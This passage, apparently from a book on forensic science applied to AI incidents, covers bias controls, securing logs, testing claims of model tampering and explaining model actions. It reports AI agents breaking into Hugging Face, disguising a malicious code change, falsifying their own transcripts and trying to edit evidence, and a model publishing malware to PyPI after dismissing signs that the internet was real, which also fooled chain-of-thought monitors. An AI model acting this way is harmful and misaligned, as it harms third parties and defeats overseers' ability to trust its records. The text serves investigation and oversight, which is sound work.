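Most of the proposed remedies control the order in which people learn things. The basic rule is that analysts should reach their conclusions about the evidence, and write them down, before they look at the suspect's sample. Dan Krane of Wright State University has presented this rule as "a controversial idea". He and ten colleagues proposed it for DNA in 2008 under the name *sequential unmasking*. A 2015 paper by Dror, Krane and others extended it to other disciplines as *linear sequential unmasking*. "Linear"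 means that the examiner works from the crime-scene evidence towards the suspect. The examiner may still notice something new after seeing the suspect's sample, but has to record it as a later observation.

The FBI adopted much of this after the Mayfield case. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), examiners must now mark the features of a crime-scene print on a photograph before they see any suspect's print. They must mark any features they notice during the comparison on a second photograph. Under this rule, Green's five extra features would have been on the second photograph, and a reviewer could have asked why he hadn't seen them before.

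The National Institute of Justice also reports that DNA mixtures are much easier to interpret when the analyst has a known person's profile, so withholding the suspect's sample can make the analysis harder. Sequential unmasking only delays the analyst's use of the profile, but if the mixture is too complex to interpret without it, the analyst may have little to write down at the first stage. The analyst should then record "inconclusive" at that stage, and the court should know that the later answer depended on the suspect's profile.

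In a *case manager* system, one person talks to the police, reads the whole file, decides what information the examiner needs for each step and withholds the rest. The case manager can know about a confession because they don't examine the evidence. They should record what they released and when, because a badly chosen release can bias the result as easily as a detective's remarks can.

*Blind verification* applies the same idea to the second examiner, who doesn't learn what the first one concluded. FBI staff first tried to build packages that mixed real prints with decoys, but this took too long. The laboratory settled on blind verification for the riskiest situation, when a conclusion concerns only one print. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team and gives them an unmarked photograph. The verifier also gets some prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, so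 a request for verification no longer implies a match. Examiners told the inspectors that they couldn't guess the first examiner's conclusion.

The FBI still uses ordinary verification, in which the second examiner knows the first examiner's result, for other identifications. It also rejected a recommendation to send disputed cases to new examiners. Instead, the two examiners first discuss their disagreement, although the inspectors had feared that one might be "talked into" agreeing. As a safeguard, the examiners must document the disagreement, and another examiner must blindly verify any resulting identification.

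None of these measures would have removed the ten features that really fit both men, and a blind verifier might have made the same mistake. The last remedy, stating the rival hypotheses first, deals with the resemblance more directly. Before the comparison, Green could have written down that a close resemblance might mean either that Mayfield had touched the bag or that the computer had found someone else with a similar print among 47 million people. He would then have had to ask which observations could distinguish the two explanations. One was the upper left part of the print, which he explained away.

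### When an AI model does the reading

In the Hugging Face investigation, the people who needed protection from bias shared the reading of the evidence with AI agents. METR's investigators gave much of it to analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of further agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Agents running the same model had made up about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack.

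The analysis agents made plain errors, such as missing a large amount of data when preparing a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a habit that a forensic psychologist would recognise.

In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with a false description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had the owner's approval too.

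Like Massey, the second agent was a poor check because it had been given the earlier conclusion. It was also a copy of the same model, so it probably shared the weakness that had produced that conclusion, and its review was more like a second look by the same examiner than an independent check.

METR saw no direct lie in this episode or elsewhere in the analysis, but its investigators weren't confident they would have noticed one. They worried that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might make an analysis agent more inclined to do the same. They expected the bias to make its account of the attackers' motives too charitable, and perhaps to exaggerate their skill. This goes beyond contextual bias, in which the examiner is still trying to get the answer right.

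A model may also favour its own outputs when grading. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the fullest set, so it was judging its own conduct in about a tenth of them. An investigator could check for favouritism by having a different company's model grade a sample of transcripts from both attacking models. If GPT-5.6 Sol were consistently more lenient than the outside model, but only on its own transcripts, that would suggest favouritism but not prove it, since the outside model could also be biased. People would need to read the disputed transcripts.

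The instructions also affect the result. When the investigators used a classifier to count the agents interested in altering their own transcripts, the figure was at least 20 percent. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, using looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Investigators should therefore choose the definition before they see the results.

People form expectations with or without AI. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so anyone who judged the agents from those alone would have expected to find attacks everywhere. OpenAI later supplied the much larger set, which it selected by whether an agent used the message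 board.

Bias is easier to study in AI readers than in human examiners. Dror and colleagues had to find examiners who had judged the same prints five years earlier and would no longer recognise them. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of its last reading, so researchers can repeat the experiment hundreds of times. They could give an analysis agent 200 transcripts with a neutral introduction, then give a fresh copy the same transcripts with a note that the agent in them had attacked a company. If the first copy reported deception in 60 transcripts and the second in 90, the note would have raised the rate by 15 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 9 points, or smaller if the analysis took into account that both copies read the same transcripts. To learn which rate is closer to the truth, the researchers would need transcripts in which they already knew whether the agent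 had been deceptive.

### A protocol for one incident

The malicious code change is a good case for a sequential protocol because it is fairly clear what happened, but not whether the agent tried to deceive the code's owner. The protocol needs a case manager and two human examiners who have not yet read about the episode.

| Stage | Who | What they see | What they record before going on |
|---|---|---|---|
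| 1 | Case manager | The whole file | The question, the rival explanations, and what each predicts |
| 2 | Analysis agents from two developers | The full transcript and a neutral question | Every relevant passage and its location, with no verdict |
| 3 | First examiner | The code change, its description and the commands that led to it | What the change would do, and whether the description was accurate |
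| 4 | First examiner | The agent's task and the access it had permission to use | Whether anyone with authority had allowed the change |
| 5 | First examiner | The agent's chain of thought and the messages it read | Which explanation fits best, and any earlier answer that has changed |
| 6 | Second examiner | The material from stages 3 to 5, in the same order | The same answers, without knowing the first examiner's |
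| 7 | Both examiners | Each other's answers, the AI-written summaries and OpenAI's account | Any change of mind, with the reason |

At stage 1 the case manager might write down three explanations. The agent may have known that the owner hadn't agreed and used the description to hide what the change did. It may have described the change carelessly, believing the owner had agreed. Or it may have copied the description from another agent without checking it. If the first explanation is right, there should be some sign that the agent wanted to avoid notice. If the second is right, there should be something the agent could have mistaken for the owner's permission. If the third is right, the same wording should appear earlier on the message board. The case manager also notes any gaps or alterations in the transcript, since this incident produced both.

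The analysis agents have to come early because no person can read through millions of words. At stage 2 the agents find the relevant passages, and the examiner reads those passages rather than a summary. The case manager adds randomly chosen stretches of transcript, which gives the examiner a chance of seeing what the agents left out.

The chain of thought comes late because it is the attacking agent's own version of events, which a reader can easily adopt, as the analysis agents' mistakes show. An examiner who has already written "the description was false, and nobody with authority had allowed the change" can still decide that the agent was honestly confused, but will have to explain why. Approval from the other attackers would appear only at stage 5, as evidence of what the agent believed, so it could no longer be mistaken for permission.

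Examiners who are asked to review a code change will guess that something went wrong. The case manager should therefore include other code changes in the batch, some of them made with permission and accurately described. Without these, the second examiner is in Massey's position and can assume that a colleague has already found something.

The full procedure would be too slow for every finding in an investigation like this one, so it makes sense to follow the FBI's example and keep the strictest treatment for the conclusions that carry the most risk, such as a finding that a model set out to deceive someone. METR's team found that short extracts from the transcripts and message board were hard to understand without much of the surrounding context, so an examiner who sees too little will misread some of them. The examiner should be able to ask for more, and the case manager should record each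 request. If the two examiners still disagree at stage 7, the investigators should publish both answers, because a reader who sees only the agreed version can't tell whether the evidence resolved the disagreement or one examiner gave way.

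## Securing the records and judging claims of tampering

Two examiners can read a transcript in the right order, without conferring, and still agree on a wrong answer because part of the transcript is missing or false. Forensic laboratories protect physical evidence with a *chain of custody*, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. A bullet, for example, travels in a sealed bag, and everyone who takes it signs for it. Digital records need the same documentation, but protecting them can be harder because in some AI incidents the agents under investigation could access the records of their own conduct.

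### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime follow an *order of volatility*, which means that they collect first whatever will vanish soonest. They start with the processor and memory and finish with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems:

| | Evidence | What it holds | How investigators lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model | Calculations in progress | The next request overwrites it, if the current one hasn't already |
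| 2 | Context window | Everything the model had in front of it, including its instructions | It goes with the request unless the operator logs it |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic | Commands and replies in transit | Nobody was capturing it |
| 4 | Memory of the host computers | The state of the agent software | It is hard to interpret even when captured |
| 5 | Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | The operator never switched logging on |
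| 6 | Document stores | Texts the model could look up | Each added or deleted document changes them |
| 7 | Agent traces and saved memory | The agent's recorded actions | The agent software didn't keep them |
| 8 | Weights | The model itself | They keep well, but the developer holds them |
| 9 | Training data and history | How the model came to be | They keep best, but rarely leave the developer |

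After an incident, it is usually too late to secure the records in the first three rows, so what the operator chose to record beforehand matters more than how fast the investigators arrive. The EU's AI Act will help with the fifth row because it requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The weights and training data in the last two rows last for years and are often the best evidence of the cause, but the people harmed seldom have access to them.

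The list has no separate row for the log of who edited and approved a model's instructions, the record that mattered in the Grok case.

Evidence that is slow to decay can still be tampered with. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left their messages in a software store, where they would have lasted a long time. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that ran the store. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It thinks material changes are unlikely but could not rule them out. Evidence that a suspect can reach should therefore go near the top of the list, however durable it is.

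Preserving a model can also make it unavailable to investigators. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just broken into another company, but it prevented METR from querying the model at all.

Sometimes the model has changed since the incident. In the example of the financial advice firm, the regulator had transcripts and a version number, and then learned that the supplier had updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that the field lacks what they call *model version attestation*, a timestamped record that others can verify, linking a behaviour to the exact model, settings, document store and serving conditions that produced it. Without such a record, investigators may test a later version of the model than the one that produced the behaviour.

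### Unaltered is not the same as complete

A record has *integrity* if nobody has altered it, and *completeness* if nothing is missing. A sealed bag is good evidence that nobody swapped the bullet inside, but no evidence that the police collected every bullet.

The standard tool for integrity is a *cryptographic hash*, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. To protect a log, the recorder links the hashes in a chain, so that each depends on the new entry and on the previous hash:

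*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose an agent reads a file, copies a password from it and logs in to a server. The recorder writes three entries and gives the last hash, *h*₃, to an outside organization. If someone later deletes the entry about the password, the remaining entries will no longer produce *h*₃, which reveals the deletion.

But if the recorder never wrote down the entry about the password, the chain has two entries, its final hash is correct, and every check succeeds. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) states that tamper-evident logging "proves integrity, never completeness". Its design assumes the worst case, in which the suspects produce the record and part of the logging system may be colluding with them.

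The proposed remedy is to number events where they happen. Software outside the agents' control would watch five points that an agent must pass through to act: model calls, tool use, messages to other agents, memory writes, and task handoffs to other agents. It would number every event before passing it on. If the log then contains messages 41 and 43 but not 42, message 42 was lost or removed.

Numbering messages reveals gaps only in the channels that somebody thought to watch. A message sent by another route never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. A dishonest recorder who also controls the numbering can renumber everything, and Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent this within a single organisation. Investigators can only hope to catch the inconsistency by comparing the log with another organisation's records.

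Another proposal is for operators to publish a signed statement, before a system starts work, of which channels they will record and how long they will keep the records. This would take little effort, and if a log turned out not to exist, a court could tell whether the operator had promised to keep it.

### How much of the Hugging Face attack METR saw

OpenAI selected, extracted and supplied everything that METR read. METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more material, and OpenAI agreed several times. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from points where an agent happened to see the current time. They checked this method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved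 for 20 actions.

Courts routinely accept evidence that has passed through an interested party's hands if its handling is well documented. Here, the documentation would include who ran each search, when, and with what search terms, along with a hash of each file made when it was extracted. A developer could also deposit hashes of its transcripts with an outside body as it records them. Investigators could then check for themselves whether anyone had edited a transcript since.

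The biggest problem was how much was missing, which hashes would not have revealed. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. To see how much of the attack these transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and had an analysis agent look for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six.

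OpenAI then repeated the exercise with a larger sample of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of them to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for some that the search had missed, the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the activity. The earlier result, three out of 15, is compatible with anything from 4 to 48 percent, so the larger sample was worth the effort.

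For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI had searched for the name of the message board, a simpler criterion that didn't depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like. The investigators drew another 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent responsible, but not the action | 6 |
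| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90 percent of it. The figures differ because some transcripts ended before the agent stopped, and others lost a section when the agent's working environment reset.

This method is worth copying in other investigations because it uses one record to measure the gaps in another. The sample of 100 is rather small, though. With one author missing, the true share of missing authors could be as high as 4.7 percent, so the sample only just supports a figure of 95 percent. By the same reasoning, the share of activity captured could be as low as 87 percent.

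A larger sample from the same board would not fix the other weakness. The messages came from the board, and OpenAI had chosen the transcripts because they mentioned it, so both sets of records would miss an agent that took part without using the board. Such agents may have existed, since some agents in the transcripts also passed files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. METR scanned its transcripts and judged that these other routes carried a small minority of the communication, but those transcripts came from agents that used the board, so they are the wrong place to look for agents that didn't. An expert should therefore present the 95 percent figure as applying only to the board, not to the whole attack.

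Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search that found these missed several cases the investigators knew about. An earlier, more general search for deception had found none of the falsification, and the investigators discovered it only on their third visit.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, which is only mildly reassuring, because a good forgery is made to be hard to find. The investigators also argued that a forgery that hides all trace of itself is far more sophisticated than a crude test, and that they would have expected to see some attempts in between. That is a reasonable argument about the entries as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular entry is authentic.

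If a finding depends on a single entry, the examiner should look for a second record that the agent could not have altered. Judging from the transcripts, for example, the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access that day, so the date does not rest on the transcripts alone.

### The transcripts that nobody searched

Anthropic's July scan missed the fourth of its incidents for a similar reason. The scan covered the roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the AI agent that did the searching had overlooked a set in which Claude also turned out to have access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, then scanned it and found the missing incident, which dated from January.

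The scan never covered the fourth transcript, so a better detector would have made no difference. The miss is strong evidence that a developer can be wrong about which of its own records are relevant, but only weak evidence about how well the scan works on the transcripts it does cover.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

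Finding all four is better than finding three, but is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 percent. The four were also known in advance, so anyone adjusting the scan could make sure it caught them.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage rejected would not help much either, because serious incidents are rare. If people read 3,000 of those 472 million transcripts and found nothing, 0.1 percent of them, or about 470,000, could still contain an incident. They would learn more by planting test cases. If outsiders hid 100 realistic fake incidents among the 481 million transcripts and the scan found every one, its miss rate for incidents of that kind would be below 3 percent.

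The planted cases should include agents that give innocent explanations for what they are doing. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led them to conclude that no real people were at risk. A search for web addresses is crude, but a model's explanations can't change the results.

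### Grading a claim that someone altered the system

An expert may also say that the records are sound but that someone tampered with the system, for example by changing the weights, rewriting the instructions or quietly substituting another model. Examiners have five main methods for checking such a claim, and they vary greatly in strength.

| Method | What the examiner needs | What a positive result shows | Strength |
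|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | The file and a trustworthy earlier hash | The file has changed | Very strong |
| Proof of inference | A proof and the provider's published commitment | The committed model produced this reply | Strong, but new and expensive |
| Same-model test | Many replies from each service | The two services behave differently | Depends on the prompts and the number of replies |
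| Fingerprint | Usually the weights | Two models are probably related, or a reply fits a model | An indicator |
| Backdoor detection | Usually the weights | The model has a suspicious weakness | Weak by itself |

The examiner calculates the hash of the weights now in use and compares it with one from before the incident. With SHA-256, a common standard, the chance that two different files happen to share a hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. As with DNA, human error is a far larger risk than coincidence. Someone may have hashed the wrong file, or taken the "before" hash after the weights had already been altered.

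A hash mismatch shows that the file changed, but not that anyone meant harm. A routine update changes the hash, and so does converting the weights to a more compact number format. If the examiner has both files, comparing them number by number can show where the weights changed, but this alone doesn't prove tampering because ordinary retraining changes the weights too.

Even if the hashes match, the archived file may not be the one that was answering requests on the day of the incident, or someone may have tampered with it before it was first hashed. If the attacker in Schneider and Breitinger's drone experiment had retrained the network before anyone hashed it, the hash would still match.

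**Same-model tests.** People outside the company can't hash the model's weights without access to them, so they compare the suspect service's behaviour with that of a trusted copy. They send both the same prompts many times and test whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same model.

The tester chooses the false positive rate, often 5 percent, at which five in every 100 honest services would fail. The miss rate depends on how different the models are and how often the provider switches them. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a prompt 50 percent of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 70 percent of the time. If the provider has replaced the model completely, about 40 replies give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the "yes" rate rises to 52 percent, and the tester needs nearly 3,900 replies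 for the same chance. At one request in a hundred, the number is close to 390,000. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same point, that the visible text does not reveal substitution when it is rare enough.

A positive result shows that behaviour differs, but not what caused the difference. The provider may have changed the hidden instructions, compressed the weights or reduced how much the model is allowed to reason, any of which could be legitimate. The test also examines only the current service, which may have changed since the incident.

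"Fingerprint" refers to two techniques. One records a compact summary of a model's internal calculations while it answers, so that a checker can later repeat the calculations and compare the results. Song points out that the checker needs the model's weights, the full text it was given and the random seed it used. A customer of a commercial service has none of these, but an investigator inside the company might have them all.

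The other technique compares two models to judge whether one derives from the other. A positive result suggests that the models are related, but it doesn't establish tampering, because developers routinely adapt each other's models, often with a licence. An expert who presents such a match should have to show how often the technique links unrelated models. Models trained by separate companies on much the same public text would be the hardest cases, and so the most useful to test.

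**Backdoor detection.** The TrojAI programme called backdoors "trojans". Some detectors search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and others look for unusual patterns in the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat backdoor checks and weight comparisons as indicators rather than automatic proof, and give no error rates for them.

The best evidence on error rates still comes from TrojAI, where false positives were a constant problem. Some of the wrongly flagged models had "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted.

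A positive result therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. It also doesn't show that the weakness contributed to the incident. To show that, the examiner would have to find the trigger in the model's input. The probability of tampering after a positive result also depends on how common tampering is to begin with.

### Proving which model replied

All these methods look for tampering after it has happened. A provider could instead attach a mathematical proof to each reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this, and argued that output alone does not reliably identify which model is responding.

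The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that ties the provider to one exact set of weights without revealing them. For each reply, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the given prompt. The customer checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights. The method treats the model's arithmetic as a huge system of equations and tests random combinations of them, so a false calculation has almost no chance of passing.

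Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the team's test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end chip. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds.

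That is fast by the standards of the field. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. But proving still takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. No company will do that much extra computing for every reply. An investigator might ask for a proof of the one reply in dispute, if the operator has kept the exact prompt and settings.

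A missing proof is not evidence of tampering, because even an honest provider might be unable to produce one. Song objects that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas the commercial systems customers use calculate in rounded decimals. Over a long reply, or when two words are almost equally likely, the two versions can choose different words.

The mathematical proof also may not apply to the software in use. The team wrote a computer-checked proof that the protocol is sound, and a slow reference checker that agreed with the fast one on every test. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all describe the same system. PCAST gave a similar warning about DNA software.

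Designs that use less computing power check only a sample of the calculation. The one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole run, but it relies on an assumption that different models leave distinguishable internal traces, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography.

Song's own system, an independent researcher's project, also samples, but it works on the rounded decimals that real services use. If a fraction *σ* of the calculation is bad and the checker examines *k* random pieces, the chance of missing every bad piece is

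(1 − *σ*)ᵏ

If half of the calculation is bad and 105 pieces are checked, the chance that the proof passes is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The chance has to be this small because a cheating provider could keep generating proofs until one passed. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success would be only about 1 in 2⁴¹.

The guarantee covers only cheating above the chosen threshold. At the default setting, a provider could substitute just under half of the words in every reply and pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent requires 691 checks instead of 105 in each of three groups, and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Proving one response from a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) already took about 450 seconds.

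Song reports no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks on five models. If the checks were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate below about 1 in 1.3 million per check. But each proof involves at least 315 checks at the standard setting, so if one failed check invalidates a proof, an honest provider could still fail on as many as 1 reply in 4,000. The tests alone therefore can't show that the rate meets the target of fewer than one in a million. For that, Song relies on a mathematical argument about the size of rounding errors, which holds only if the chips behave as specified.

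Hardware makers also offer chips that sign a statement of what they ran. This takes far fewer resources, but it means trusting the manufacturer's keys and software instead, and it works only on certain chips.

A valid proof shows only what the committed model wrote, which is less than a jury might assume. It doesn't rule out a backdoor in the model from the start, and it doesn't show whether an outside tool gave the model true information or what happened on a server afterwards. A proof would have added little in the Hugging Face case, where hardly anyone disputes which models took part.

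Song's commitment would have been more useful in the Grok case because it covers the hidden instructions as well as the weights. A reply given under altered instructions would not match the published commitment, so outsiders could have seen that something had changed without relying on xAI's word. To find out who changed it, they would still have needed xAI's access logs and some assurance that nobody had edited them.

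## Working out why a model acted as it did

Even when the logs are complete and nobody has tampered with the system, investigators may be unable to explain why a model acted as it did. The transcript of Mythos 5's attack through PyPI records every command and a great deal of reasoning, yet Anthropic published an account of the model's motives in July and withdrew it in September.

Incidents are hard to explain partly because each has several causes of different kinds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, borrows from safety engineering to sort these causes into three types. *System-related* factors come from how developers built the model, such as dangerous material in its training data. *Contextual* factors come from the situation, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. *Cognitive* factors are failures in how the agent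 handled the information it had, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

The PyPI incident probably involved all three. Someone had left an internet connection open, although the instructions said there wasn't one. The model read signs of the real internet as features of a simulation, presumably because something in its training made that likely. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which would make the open connection a necessary cause. But an agent can find an open connection without publishing malware through it, so the connection alone doesn't explain what the model did.

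In September 2026 Anthropic set out four methods for explaining it.

| Method | What it assumes | Limits that Anthropic states |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model wrote down what drove its actions | Models don't write down everything |
| Asking follow-up questions | The model knows why it acted and answers honestly | Answers change with the wording of the question |
| Resampling edited transcripts | The replay is close enough to the real situation | Inserted text and simulated replies are imperfect, and only part of the run is replayed |
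| Reading internal activations | The tool translates the model's internal state correctly | One tool can invent things, and the other gives only single words |

Anthropic gives no error rate for any of the four methods, so none has foundational validity in PCAST's sense. It says it trusts the first two most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, which is the same argument fingerprint examiners made for decades. The July mistake also came from taking the model's written reasoning at face value, which is a reason to trust that method less.

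### What the model wrote

Investigators using the first method read each passage of reasoning next to the action that followed it. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on the PyPI plan between actions 60 and 69. At action 81 it noticed PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it recognised that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people and unacceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on.

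The model's reasoning treated the results of its commands as part of a simulation 72 percent of the time and didn't address whether they were simulated 27 percent of the time. Anthropic found only three places in the transcript (1 percent) where the reasoning clearly took a result as a sign of the real internet.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise such signs by showing each result to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asking whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real.

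The 79 and 1 percent figures measure different things. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the incident raised the subject only unprompted. The copies also lacked the original instructions' statement that there was no internet access. Suppose the model reasonably started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic result was three times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. One result would lower the odds to about 333 to 1, and the model would be right to dismiss it. After seven independent results, the odds would be about 2 to 1 in favour of the real internet.

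The model saw far more than seven. They weren't independent, since a good enough imitation of the internet would produce all of them, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in such an imitation. Its starting assumption can therefore explain some of the gap, though hardly all of it. It would also help to know how often the copies judge simulated results to be real. If they did so 79 percent of the time, we could learn nothing about the evidence from their answers.

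The internal research model ran tests but still concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It labelled 31 percent of the evidence from that period as real, while fresh copies labelled 66 percent as real. The original result wasn't a fluke, because the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time when Anthropic replayed the same stretch.

### What the model said when asked

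For the second method, Anthropic cut off the PyPI transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the reply. Just after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero by the time it published the package. Signs that it was on the real internet accumulated throughout that period, so a fair reading of the evidence should have made these acknowledgments more common.

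The figure then jumped to about 40 percent after a *compaction*, when the model's own summary replaces an overlong transcript. Nothing outside the model had changed. A model's description of its situation can evidently depend on how it last summarised that situation, so the summary is a contextual factor worth preserving as evidence.

The answers also depended on who was supposed to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and in 27 percent when the question described the reply as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with humans. Perhaps it does, but asking for a private note may also in itself make the model more likely to acknowledge harm.

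Pressing the model made its answers less reliable. At action 81, it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5 percent a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. When the model had admitted some possibility of harm, such challenges led it to withdraw the admission 56 percent of the time and to stop or scale back its actions only 7 percent of the time. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed.

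None of these conversations took place during the incident. A human's question is a sign that someone is watching and cares about harm, and the model had no sign of either while it worked alone. The answers are good evidence of how Mythos 5 responds to questions, but weaker evidence of why it acted as it did before anyone asked.

### Changing one thing and running it again

*Resampling* tests what caused an action without relying on the model's account of itself. Investigators restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change one detail, and let it continue many times. If the model attacks less often after the change, the original detail helped cause the attack, at least from that point on.

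Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, when it was still exploring, and at action 67, just before it committed to the upload. In some replays, Anthropic added signs of the real internet, such as details of genuine security certificates, and in others it added signs of a simulation. Each replay ran for five turns, with another Claude model simulating the internet's replies.

With the added signs of reality at action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. At action 58, that share was between 74 and 89 percent whatever Anthropic added. In one replay, the model wrote that the package index looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

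Anthropic then inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In those replays, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

If Mythos 5 had been mistaken about where it was, stronger signs that the target was real should have made it attack less. If it had been indifferent to harming real people, being told so outright should have made no difference. The results count against both explanations. They fit a model that kept attacking as long as the evidence left some room for the target to be fake, which Anthropic describes as a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness.

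The experiment supports recklessness more directly than bias. A model that read the evidence fairly, but was willing to attack any target it wasn't certain was real, would have behaved in much the same way. The outright statement is also strange output for network software, so Mythos 5 may have stopped because it took the statement as a warning from whoever was running the exercise.

Whether investigators detect a change in behaviour also depends on how many replays they run. With 50 replays in each group, for example, they would miss a true fall in the behaviour's rate from 45 to 30 percent nearly two times out of three.

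**Replays that start in the middle.** A replay from action 67 begins with 66 actions that the model has already taken. It can show what keeps an attack going, but it is less informative about what started it. Anthropic measured how much this matters by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the harmful action | Replays in which the model stopped |
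|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of its own activity were enough to make the model disregard an instruction it otherwise nearly always obeyed. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning. Anthropic also built complete simulations, in which the model starts from the beginning. Mythos 5 still took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of these, so momentum from a borrowed transcript can't be the whole explanation.

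The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays, so the original stop was lucky. An investigator who had only the transcript would have credited the model with good judgement.

With a made-up company name in place of the real one, the figure was zero, so the name did matter. When Anthropic wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, the model always backed off if the opening called the situation real and never did if it called the situation simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14 percent of the time. This control suggests that inserting any text at all may change the model's behaviour.

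A low stopping rate over ten actions doesn't mean the model would never have stopped. If every stretch of ten actions carried a separate 5.5 percent chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if the same runs would keep going every time, the attack could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

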